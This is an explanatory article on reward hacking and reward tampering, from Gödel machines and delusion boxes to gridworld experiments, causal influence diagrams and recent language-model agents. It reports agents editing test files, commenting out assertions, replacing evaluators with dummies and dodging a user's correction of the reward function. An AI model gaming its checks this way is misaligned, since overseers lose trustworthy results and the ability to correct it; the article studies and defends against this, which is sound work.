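# When a policy can influence the inputs its reward is computed from

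## How a reward can depend on things the policy changes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its attempts at a task. A grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. Researchers call the system being trained the policy because, mathematically, it is a rule that maps observations to actions. Some policies steer robots or choose posts for a social network. In most recent work, the policy is a large language model, which writes text and, when it works as an "agent", also runs commands and edits files.

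The grader computes the reward from inputs such as a sensor reading, a customer's reply or the result of a software test. The policy can often change these inputs, though designers tend to treat them as facts it can only respond to. A robot can cover its camera, a chatbot can flatter the customer, and a coding agent can edit the test. Training may then strengthen the habit of changing the inputs instead of the skill the designers wanted.

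*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the observed reward, which the policy receives, from the intended reward, which it would receive if the reward measured the task as its designers meant. Reward hacking means getting a high observed reward by any means other than doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a growing gap between the two rewards, as training moves the model toward outputs that earn a high observed reward while their intended reward falls.

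### What the grader reads

For language models, the score may come from people's preferences (usually through a second model trained to predict them), from a program that checks the result, or from a judge, which is a language model that scores another model's work. Many judges follow a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes how the judge scores the response on each criterion and how the reward can be the weighted sum of those scores. If accuracy has weight 3 and clarity has weight 1, an answer with full marks for accuracy and half marks for clarity would get 3.5.

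All of these rewards fit the form R(y, c). Here y is the submitted work, c is the reward context, meaning everything else that enters the calculation, and R is the rule or program that turns the two into a number. Quite different things serve as c:

- Observations. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination and stops driving.
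- A person's state. A recommender system that earns its score by predicting clicks can predict better, or it can change its users until they are easier to predict, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out.
- Rubrics, which some training systems rewrite in response to the policy's answers.
- Reference answers, against which a program or a judge compares the submitted one.
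- Examples, fixed or retrieved from a collection, that a judge reads before it scores.
- Tests that the grader runs on submitted code.
- Logs and reports. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), on benchmarks for coding agents, includes the case of an evaluator that accepts a report of success without checking it.

A judge's verdict can change with its context even when the thing it judges stays the same. In the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a judge had to decide whether the tests in a set of coding tasks matched the written instructions. Measured against human annotators, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 75.0 percent with no extra material, 78.7 percent with a few examples, and 81.2 percent with both the examples and the reference solution. Bad context can presumably make a judge less accurate.

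### Four ways to a higher score

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a function that reads dates and fails on leap years. A test file calls the function on several dates and compares the results with the correct ones. A scoring script runs the file and gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The repaired function is y, the test file is c and the scoring script is R.

The agent can do better work: it finds the faulty leap-year rule and corrects it.

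The agent can exploit the reward without changing how it is computed. If the tests try only two leap days, the agent can add two special cases that return the expected answers and leave the rule broken. The tests were always too weak to catch this. Looking up the published fix online is another example, since the agent learns what will pass without altering the grader.

A policy can change the inputs its reward is computed from. For example, if a function returns the wrong dates, the policy can rewrite the test file to expect those dates. The scoring script still runs as written, but on false information. *Who Grades the Agent?* describes a similar case, in which an agent commented out a failing assertion (the line that states what the result should be) in the code it had to fix.

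A policy can also change the reward function, by overwriting the scoring script with one that always reports success. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes leading models that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task instead of solving it. *Who Grades the Agent?* reports that in one of METR's tests, a model replaced the evaluator with a dummy program that accepted every submission.

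Researchers use the term "reward tampering" in different ways. Wang and colleagues list it among the near-synonyms of reward hacking. Everitt and colleagues reserve it for inappropriate influence on the reward process, which excludes special-casing a weak test. They also point out that whether something is tampering depends not only on the behavior but also on what the designers count as the reward function and how much influence they meant to allow. A test file is a program, so one could call it part of R, but it counts as an input here because the scoring script reads it. An agent whose job is to write new tests does nothing wrong when it edits the test file.

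An experimenter can still check for both special-casing and edited tests. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), each of 20 coding tasks came with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so no faithful solution could pass them all. An attempt counted as cheating if the agent edited the test file, or if its finished code passed the contradictory test after the researchers restored the original tests.

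### Why training does not tell them apart

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy produces the output y. For an agent, y in this formula has to include the commands it ran on the way as well as the work it handed in. Policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms in common use for language models, sample outputs and move the policy's parameters in the direction

E[R(y, c) ∇log π(y)]

where ∇log π(y) is the change of parameters that makes y more likely and E is an average over attempts. The higher the reward, the stronger the push toward repeating that output.

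Now let the context depend on what the policy did, and write p(c | y) for the probability of ending up with context c after output y. The expected reward is

J = Σ_y π(y) Σ_c p(c | y) R(y, c)

The policy's parameters appear only in π(y). The factor p(c | y) describes how a file system or a person responds to an action, and that response is the same whichever parameters produced the action. Differentiating, and using the identity ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), gives

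∇J = E[R(y, c) ∇log π(y)]

and p(c | y) has dropped out as a separate factor. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, proved a general version. The update for each random choice depends on the sum of all the costs (or rewards) downstream of that choice, and it needs no formula for the steps in between. This is a great convenience, because a developer can train a policy in an environment that nobody has modeled. It also leaves the update with no information about how an action raised the reward.

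Comparing two outputs, y and y′, makes the mixture visible. Moving from y to y′ changes the expected reward by

Σ_c p(c | y) [R(y′, c) − R(y, c)] + Σ_c [p(c | y′) − p(c | y)] R(y′, c)

The part before the plus sign is the difference the work makes when the context stays as it was under y. The part after it is what y′ gains by changing the context, and training uses only the total of the two.

If c instead comes from a distribution p(c) that no output can affect, the part after the plus sign is zero. The gradient formula looks the same, but an output now gets credit only for its score in contexts it did not affect. Causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show what can affect what, represent this by omitting the arrow from the action to c. Using such a distribution removes the incentive to edit the test file, and also the incentive to overwrite the scoring script if the script counts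 as part of c. The incentive to special-case remains, because code that exploits weak tests scores well on them regardless of who controls the file.

The same holds for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which is now common for language models. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, so above-average answers become more likely and below-average ones less likely. Suppose that in eight attempts at the date task, three pass honestly, one passes with an edited test file and four fail, so the average reward is 0.5. In a simple variant described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the algorithm only subtracts this average, so every passing attempt gets +0.5, including the one with the edited file.

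### The incentive in numbers

Let honest work on the date task pass the fixed tests with probability 0.4. The agent can also loosen the tests and submit a stub, here a function that does nothing useful, and this passes with probability 0.9. Assume that a solution is worth 1 to the user if it passes the original tests and 0 if it does not, and that the stub always fails them. If the agent tampers in a share q of its attempts, then

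observed reward = 0.4(1 − q) + 0.9q = 0.4 + 0.5q

real value = 0.4(1 − q)

When the agent can't change the tests used for grading, the stub earns nothing, so the observed reward is also 0.4(1 − q).

| Share of attempts that tamper | Observed reward, tests editable | Observed reward, tests out of reach | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1% | 0.405 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| 50% | 0.650 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
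| 100% | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |

Switching from honest work to tampering lowers the reward by 0.4 through the work and raises it by 0.9 through the context, a net gain of 0.5. Training that starts with 1 percent tampering therefore pushes the rate toward 100 percent. A designer who watched only the reward would see it more than double while the real value fell to zero. If the agent can't edit the tests, the same switch lowers the reward by 0.4, so training reduces tampering instead. Tampering can only grow if the agent sometimes tries the edit. At exactly 0 percent, no attempt earns the 0.9, so the update has no tampering to reinforce.

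Some graders already limit the agent's ability to tamper with its reward. The grader in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) rebuilds the program from the agent's source files and runs it under a user account that can neither write the reward file nor read the expected outputs. It also shuts down the agent's processes before computing the reward. In *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning engineering, agents commonly tried to tamper with an evaluator they could edit, and locking the evaluator eliminated the attempts.

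*The Verification Horizon* reports pass rates from training in an environment that the team had partly hardened. About 60 percent of all attempts passed, compared with 47 percent of those that tampered with the tests and 41 percent of those that tampered with the evaluation harness, the software that runs the tests. These rates fit the arithmetic only loosely, because agents may tamper more on hard tasks, and an attempt that edits a test can still contain a working fix. Attempts that retrieved a published solution, which does not change the grading, passed 72 percent of the time.

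### Credited influence and drift

When a coding agent edits a test and the grader then reads it, the reward for that same attempt at the task goes up. This is credited influence, which means the policy affects the reward context within the episode being scored (here, the attempt), so the training update strengthens the actions that caused the effect.

The reward context can also drift, meaning that it changes as the policy changes over many updates, without any single action being rewarded for causing the change. Suppose developers rewrite a rubric every week after reading the policy's latest answers. As the answers get longer, the developers may come to expect length and require more detail in the next rubric. The policy has then changed the rubric, though no answer scored higher for its effect on the following week's version. Shan and Shao warn of feedback loops and "criterion drift" in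 systems where the rubric and the policy update together.

In symbols, drift makes the context depend on the policy's parameters θ as a whole, through a distribution p_θ(c), and not on the particular output y. The full gradient of expected reward is then

E[R(y, c) ∇log π(y)] + E[R(y, c) ∇log p_θ(c)]

and ordinary training leaves out everything after the plus sign. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced a framework for such cases, in which deploying a policy shifts both the rewards and the behavior of the environment. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derived the full gradient for it. It has two terms that the usual formula lacks, one for the shift in rewards and one for the shift in how the environment moves from state to state. Their example is a bank whose lending gradually changes the average credit score of later applicants. An algorithm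 with the extra terms can steer toward a population that repays its loans, which a bank may well want. With a rubric as the context, the same terms would give the policy a reason to bend the rubric.

The details of the training set-up determine whether a learner gets credit for influencing its inputs. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if it were not there. In one of their tests, a program predicts two numbers, and a deliberately bad prediction of one makes the other easier to predict at the next step. Programs trained with ordinary gradient training, which scores each step separately, did not learn to exploit this effect. The researchers then added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst of several learners with copies of the best. With this loop, the learners could exploit the effect, often to a high degree, even though error was measured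 in the same way.

GRPO can cancel the credit for editing a test file, because it compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If each of eight attempts has its own copy of the file, an edit raises only that attempt's reward. If all eight share one file and the edit raises every reward equally, the average rises by the same amount, so no attempt gets credit for the edit. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes the extreme case, in which all the attempts succeed and the rewards produce no update.

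Credited influence requires that the policy be able to affect the tests or rubric during an episode. If developers keep the tests out of its reach, or fix the rubric before an attempt begins, training stops strengthening that influence. Drift can continue, because a rubric that is locked during every episode can still change from week to week as the policy changes. To stop drift, developers have to freeze the context for the whole training run or keep checking it against a standard that the policy does not affect. Either credited influence or drift could make a rubric change during training. To tell which is responsible, an experimenter has to block the policy's influence on the rubric within the episode and see whether the rubric keeps changing.

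## Delusion boxes and corrupted rewards, 2003 to 2017

Well before language models could edit files, theorists asked what an ideally rational agent would do if it could change its own goal or senses.

### Rewriting the goal

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), an early formal treatment, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. It starts with axioms about its hardware, its environment and its own code, and a utility function that scores how well things go. A proof searcher looks for a proof that some rewrite would bring higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the program makes the change.

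The rewrite may also replace the utility function, but only if the change is provably better according to the old function. Suppose the utility function counts the chess games the machine will win. A new function that always returned the maximum would leave the machine no reason to play, so it would win fewer games and score lower under the old function. The machine therefore has no reason to tamper with its reward function. Everitt and colleagues (2021) cite a 2007 version of this idea as a forerunner of the design they call current-reward-function optimization.

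The rule protects the utility function but does not protect its inputs. In Schmidhuber's standard formula, utility is the expected sum of future reward signals, so a machine that finds a way to feed itself higher signals increases its utility. Schmidhuber mentions "uninteresting" environments in which the best course is to repeat one action that activates a pleasure center, as quickly as possible, forever. In such an environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

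### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave this shortcut a general form. Their delusion box stands for any mechanism that lets an agent modify its inputs before it receives them. At every step the agent sends out an ordinary action for the world and a small program d for the box. The world returns an observation oᵉ, the box applies the program, and the agent receives

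o = d(oᵉ)

The delusion box's function, d, initially leaves observations unchanged. The agent can replace it with a program that, for example, sets the reward in each observation to its maximum of 1 and leaves everything else as it was. Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not prevent this.

Ring and Orseau modeled their agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power. Such an agent treats every computer program that could have produced its past observations as a hypothesis about the world, weights each by a prior probability, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. According to an entry on the forum LessWrong (2020), Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel. Ring and Orseau compared four agents of this kind, which differ in what they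 maximize and how far ahead they look.

| Agent | What earns utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each observation | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal, the sooner the better | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
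| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out many hypotheses | Does not use it consistently |

For the reinforcement learner, the argument compares two bounds. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the existence of a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using one. Trying to use the box is worth at least P, even if the attempt earns nothing in worlds that have no box. Abstaining is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if everything goes perfectly in those worlds. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

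P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that averages 0.5 without the box has to be two-thirds sure that the box exists, and one that averages 0.9 has to be about 91 percent sure. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can make the agent sure enough.

The goal-seeking agent needs less confidence that faking success will work. Its utility halves with every step of delay, so if faking success takes two steps and real success takes five, the agent prefers faking when the chance that it works is more than one in eight.

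The knowledge-seeking agent doesn't use the delusion box because it can't learn anything from observations it wrote itself. It tries to minimize the prior probability of its history, since an improbable history fits few hypotheses. While the box shows the agent the output of its own program, every hypothesis that includes a box fits equally well, so the probability can't fall below their combined prior. To rule out more of them, the agent needs observations that the box hasn't altered. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that already knows its true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

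An agent that uses the box can still be active. In a second set-up, the environment can overwrite the agent's code. A reinforcement learner with a box can collect a reward of 1 at every step as long as its code stays intact. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, its best behavior is identical to that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. It can also watch for threats because it has to fake only the reward, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can't see threats.

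Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with supporting arguments, most of which are not full proofs. Unlike a policy trained by gradient updates, their agents plan ahead and can calculate a delusion box's value before using it.

### Utility over a model of the world

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. But its designers would have trouble assigning it tasks, because it values only information. Hibbard wanted a remedy that would work for many kinds of agent, and in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed to stop computing utility directly from observations.

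Hibbard's agent first infers a model of the world from its history of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the state of that model. For a history h, a model q and the possible hidden states z,

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

This is the average utility of the hidden states, weighted by how probable each one is given what the agent has done and seen. Hibbard compares it with his concern for his dogs when they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and a film on television does not change that belief.

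His worked example has three variables, s, r and v, each true or false. At every step, v takes the old value of r, and r takes the old value of s. A fixed rule computes the new s from the old r and v, and the result is flipped with probability 0.01. The agent sees s and v but never r. It earns 1 when its guess matches r and 0 otherwise. It can also overwrite what it sees with values it chooses, which serves as a delusion box.

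An agent that leaves its observations alone knows r exactly, because r is the s it saw one step earlier. If it overwrites that observation, it has to calculate r instead, and it will be right with probability 0.99. The longer it stays blind, the more reversals it misses, until its guess is right only slightly more than half the time. Faking the observations doesn't change r, so it can only lower the agent's expected utility. Hibbard proves that in this example the agent will not use the box. This works only if the history includes the agent's actions, since otherwise the agent couldn't account for having blinded itself.

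Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof. The result also depends on the random reversals. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations, so it loses its reason to keep them accurate. The designers must also describe the goal before the agent has learned the model that must contain it. In the example, the phrase "the variable that is not observed" happens to identify r. For an agent whose utility depends on whether "John Smith is healthy", something in its learned model has to match John Smith and his health. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

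In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) connects the box to a 1954 experiment, the origin of the term "wireheading", in which rats pressed a bar to send current to the reward center of their brains. He grants that his remedy needs an accurate model of the world, but replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. For example, it may mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself. Everitt et al. (2021) point out that Hibbard solved the problem only in specific cases. Their own formal designs include rewards based on the agent's beliefs.

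### When the observed reward may be false

Hibbard's agent uses its observations as evidence about the world. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked when such evidence is good enough to recover the intended reward, which they call the true reward. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states and each state pays a reward. To this they added a corruption function C for every state s:

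observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s))

In an honest state, C leaves the true reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower state.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (2017) measures an agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the environment. By its "no free lunch" theorem, if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

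The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 0.8 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. In one world, the kitchen's observed reward is accurate, but the shower's true reward is 0.1. In the mirror world, the true rewards are 0.2 and 0.9, and a different corruption function produces the same observed rewards. The robot must therefore behave the same way in both worlds. In either room, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so any behavior that increases its total true reward in one world reduces it by the same amount in the other.

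Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent can still fail almost completely when it treats observed reward as evidence of the true reward and maximizes the true reward it expects. This can happen even if only two states are corrupt, good states are plentiful and the agent can reach any state. With n states that might be corrupt, they constructed cases in which the average loss per step approaches 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 for a hundred states. The agent settles on the state that looks best and never receives information that would show that state's reward is corrupt.

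An ordinary reinforcement learner learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If a corrupt state gives a high reward, the agent may never receive evidence that the reward is wrong. Decoupled feedback removes this restriction by letting the agent receive an evaluation of one state while it is in another. For example, a person in the kitchen can tell the robot the value of standing in the shower. Researchers later tested this separation in experiments on decoupled approval.

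Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, of which at most one is corrupt. An ordinary learner observes each state's reward only in that state, and it observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also both be 0, if the second state is corrupt, or both be 1, if the first is. If the agent instead receives a report of both rewards in each state, and both reports are 0 and 1, then those must be the true rewards, because both states would have to be corrupt for the reports to be false.

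If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward from a report received in a state known to be safe, or by majority vote among reports received in more than 2q different states. With two corrupt states, the vote requires reports from at least five states. The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the report, as with a faulty sensor. A supervisor who misjudges showers wherever the agent is would break that assumption.

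Without feedback from elsewhere, an agent can partly protect itself by choosing at random among the states that look good, a method known as quantilization. One experiment used a small grid with four goal tiles worth 0.9 each and one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, averaged 0.92 in observed reward and 0.009 in true reward. A quantilizing agent that chose among tiles with an observed reward of at least 0.8 averaged about the same observed reward and 0.77 in true reward, though its results varied widely from run to run. The method works when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

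All of these results assume that the corruption function is fixed. Everitt and colleagues left open what happens if the agent's actions can change it, giving the example of an agent that builds a delusion box around itself. A coding agent that edits its tests comes close to that case.

### The bucket

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) turned the delusion box into an environment where a learning algorithm could be trained. In its tomato-watering task, the agent moves around a small grid and waters a tomato plant by walking onto its tile. At every step, each watered tomato has a 3 percent chance of drying out. The observed reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered, while a performance function hidden from the agent counts those that actually are.

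When the agent stands in one particular cell of the grid, a bucket covers its head and every tomato looks watered. Staying there earns the maximum observed reward while the plants dry out. This is a simple case of reward-input tampering, because the reward function still counts correctly but its input is false.

Leike and colleagues object to their own test on the grounds that the agent can't distinguish the bucket cell from a clever solution, such as a switch for a sprinkler that waters every plant, because the observed reward would be the same. They reply that an agent can do better if it has other sources of information, and they point to decoupled feedback. They trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, across their set of environments. Both learned to earn high observed reward but did poorly on the hidden measure wherever it differed from that reward. Leike and colleagues expected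 this because neither algorithm has a way to handle the problem.

### The 2026 rerun with language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds to text and gave them to four language models without any training on the task. Each model played 100 episodes over five random seeds, with at most 50 steps per episode. The prompt showed the grid, the symbol for the agent, the four possible moves and the last few steps. It did not mention a goal, a reward or any safety rule. In tomato watering the average scores were:

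| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Only the bucket can make the two scores differ, so three of the models must have spent time under it. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had identical scores, which suggests that it avoided the bucket, and it also kept the most tomatoes watered. Çağatan and Zhao put the highest possible observed score at roughly 55 and the highest possible hidden score at roughly 15, so none of the models did well on either measure.

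This is weak evidence that the models were after reward, since they had no information about what earned it. A model could walk into the bucket to find out what the cell does. The researchers checked whether the missing instructions explained such gaps, but only in another environment, Boat Race, where the agent should sail laps around a track. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without being told. A good hidden score can also be misleading. In a test of whether agents accept being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the tile that shuts it down for an item to collect.

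Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train smaller models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used only four environments to save compute: Absent Supervisor, Boat Race, Island Navigation and Distributional Shift. Tomato watering was not among them, so the runs do not show whether training would teach a language model to use the bucket.

Observed and hidden reward differ in only two of those environments. In Boat Race, the models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow tile, which gives reward each time the agent enters it in the right direction. At 7 billion parameters, observed reward rose from about −24 to 22, while hidden reward rose from about −23 to only around 0. In Absent Supervisor, the observed reward includes a penalty for crossing a certain tile only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always includes it. The largest model reached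 an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25 in a run that had not fully converged. Neither exploit changes what the reward function reads, so both are reward hacking without tampering.

The researchers blame poor exploration, saying that the models find a rewarding shortcut early and never try the safe route. They tried assigning credit to individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their own history and rewarding more varied output, but none of these closed the gap. Poor exploration can be only part of the explanation, because when the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more observed reward than the safe route. In Boat Race, according to Leike and colleagues, going back and forth earns as much as sailing laps, so a model that had tried both would have no reason to prefer the laps. In the tomato garden, a policy that explored more thoroughly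 would be more likely to find the bucket and stay there.

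## Causal diagrams of the incentive, 2019 to 2021

The delusion box and the bucket are specific cases in which an agent gains from false inputs. Between 2019 and 2021, Tom Everitt of DeepMind and several co-authors developed a more general test that designers can use to find such cases before building a system. The test requires only a diagram of what can affect what.

### How to read the diagrams

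A causal influence diagram is a graph made of nodes and arrows. Each node stands for something that can turn out in different ways, and its shape shows its role:

- A square is a decision, something the agent chooses.
- A diamond is a utility, a number the agent tries to make as large as possible. In reinforcement learning, this is the reward. If there are several diamonds, the agent maximizes their expected sum.
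- A circle is a chance node, which covers everything else, such as the weather or the contents of a file.

A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first can directly affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision is an information link, which means that the agent knows the value of the node where the arrow starts when it decides. The agent can base its choice only on these values. The arrows never form a loop.

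*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well on a test and has to decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision, illness and the number of graduate students all affect attendance, and both attendance and the decision affect the test results. The lecturer knows how many graduate students there are but not who will fall ill, so the diagram has a dotted arrow to the decision from the number of graduate students but not from illness.

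The lecturer has a reason to influence attendance, because the decision can affect attendance, which can affect the results. Less illness would help too, but no arrow leads from the decision to illness, so the lecturer cannot influence it.

Analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people make decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used the diagrams to predict what a machine-learning system will do when it optimizes an objective. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering, deception and manipulation among the problems that researchers have since modeled this way.

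### The path test

Roughly, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it can change its reward by changing X. *Agent Incentives* makes this precise with a comparison between what happens and what would have happened. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

Here U is the total reward and X_d is the value X would have had if the agent had chosen d. U_{X_d} is the reward when X takes that value while everything else still responds to the agent's actual decision. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) describes this as giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy acts on the world only through X, and the other acts in every other way. The incentive exists if the copy that acts through X affects the reward.

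In the date-repair task, the optimal policy loosens the tests and submits a stub, which then passes with probability 0.9. Let X be the test file and d be honest work. X_d is then the original test file, but the agent still submits the stub, which always fails the original tests. The expected reward drops from 0.9 to 0, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the test file. If the agent cannot change the file, X_d equals X, so the two sides of the formula are equal.

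The graphical test does not use these numbers. *Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows forward) runs from the decision through X to a utility node. X may itself be that utility node.

For one half of the proof, suppose there is no such path. Then either the decision can't reach X, so X has the same value for every d, or X can't reach the reward, so the value of X doesn't affect it. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal.

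The other half of the proof must show that any diagram with such a path is compatible with at least one world in which the incentive exists. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, constructs such a world. The decision is 0 or 1, every node on the path copies the node before it, and everything else is set at 0. The best decision is 1, which earns a reward of 1. If the decision is 1 but X takes the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the reward is 0.

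This proves only that some system with the same arrows contains the incentive. In the system the designer cares about, an arrow may carry no influence, as when a scoring script loads the test file and then ignores it. Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to show that an incentive is absent. The test also does not measure how strong an incentive is, and Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often incentives exist where the arrows allow them.

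The agent may not act on the incentive even when it exists. Suppose the stub passed the loosened tests only 30 percent of the time. Honest work, which passes 40 percent of the time, would then be the better choice. Loosened tests would presumably still raise the score of honest code, so the test file would still meet the definition even though the best available action does not change it.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) used an earlier, broader test that identified variables the agent would benefit from setting, whether or not it could affect them. Carey and colleagues objected that, under this test, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so. Requiring the path to start at the agent's decision removes such cases.

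Everitt and colleagues give a further rule for observations. If every path from an observation to the reward passes through the agent's own decisions, the agent's only reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative about something else, so the agent has no reason to falsify it. For example, a homeowner deciding whether to water the lawn would gain from a more accurate weather forecast but not from a false one, because the forecast affects the grass only through what the homeowner does.

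The theorem covers a single decision, but most agents make many. Carey shows that one can apply the test to one decision by treating all the others as chance nodes. The incentive is absent if no path exists, but if there is a path, whether the incentive is present can depend on the other decisions. For example, the second digit entered on a two-digit combination lock matters only if the first is right.

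The result also depends on what the designer treats as the agent. Carey's example is Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram treats the whole learner as an agent that maximizes reward, the next state of the world lies on a path to the reward. If it treats only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the next state becomes a side effect and the path disappears, even though the system is the same. A missing path is therefore weak reassurance when the diagram leaves out a part of the system that learns.

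### Changing what diamonds are worth

Everitt and colleagues applied the diagrams to a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The task is to bring diamonds to a goal area and keep rocks out of it, so the intended reward at each time step is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks in that area.

In the diagram of ordinary reinforcement learning, each action A has a solid arrow to the next state S, and each state has a solid arrow to its reward R. The reward function has no node because it is assumed never to change. In a real system, it is a program on a computer, and the agent may be able to change it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this by splitting the state into two nodes, one for the reward function's settings and one for the rest of the world. Without that split, the diagram doesn't distinguish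 tampering with the reward function from the ordinary ways an action affects reward through the state.

One version of the grid makes these settings changeable:

R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in goal area)

Each Θ is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile in the grid. When the agent steps on that tile, the sign flips. Another tile represents the user, and stepping on it sets both Θs to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The episode starts with mistaken settings that reward rocks instead of diamonds.

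The designers assume that the agent will not dodge the user or step on the settings tiles. Everitt and colleagues define reward function tampering as influencing the reward function by making such an assumption fail. Dodging the user also counts as tampering because it prevents a correction to the reward function.

Suppose the grid holds one diamond and two rocks. The reward at each step then depends on the settings as follows:

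| In the goal area | Starting settings | Settings after a visit to the user | Both settings at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two rocks | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| One diamond and two rocks | 1 | −1 | 3 |

An agent that behaves as the designers assumed can earn at most 1 per step, by delivering the diamond. An agent that dodges the user can earn 2 with the rocks. An agent earns the most, 3, by setting both numbers to +1 and delivering everything, which is what an optimal standard agent does in the example. A standard agent maximizes the reward it will actually receive.

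Writing Θᴿ for the settings, the tampering path in the diagram is

A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → R₂

The first action changes the settings, which change the next reward. The designers wanted the agent to earn its reward by moving the diamond, along the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂. Everitt and colleagues conclude in their Claim 1 that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. They say "may" because the path allows the incentive but does not guarantee it. They note that the agent gains nothing by changing a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state.

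### Fake diamonds on the lens

In the other version, the reward function stays as it was and the agent can falsify what it receives. The agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of its position, and the reward function uses the same view:

R_t = number of diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area

Stepping on one special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and stepping on another adds fake rocks. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to little pictures taped to the camera lens. The fakes move with the agent, and trying to add a fifth clears them all.

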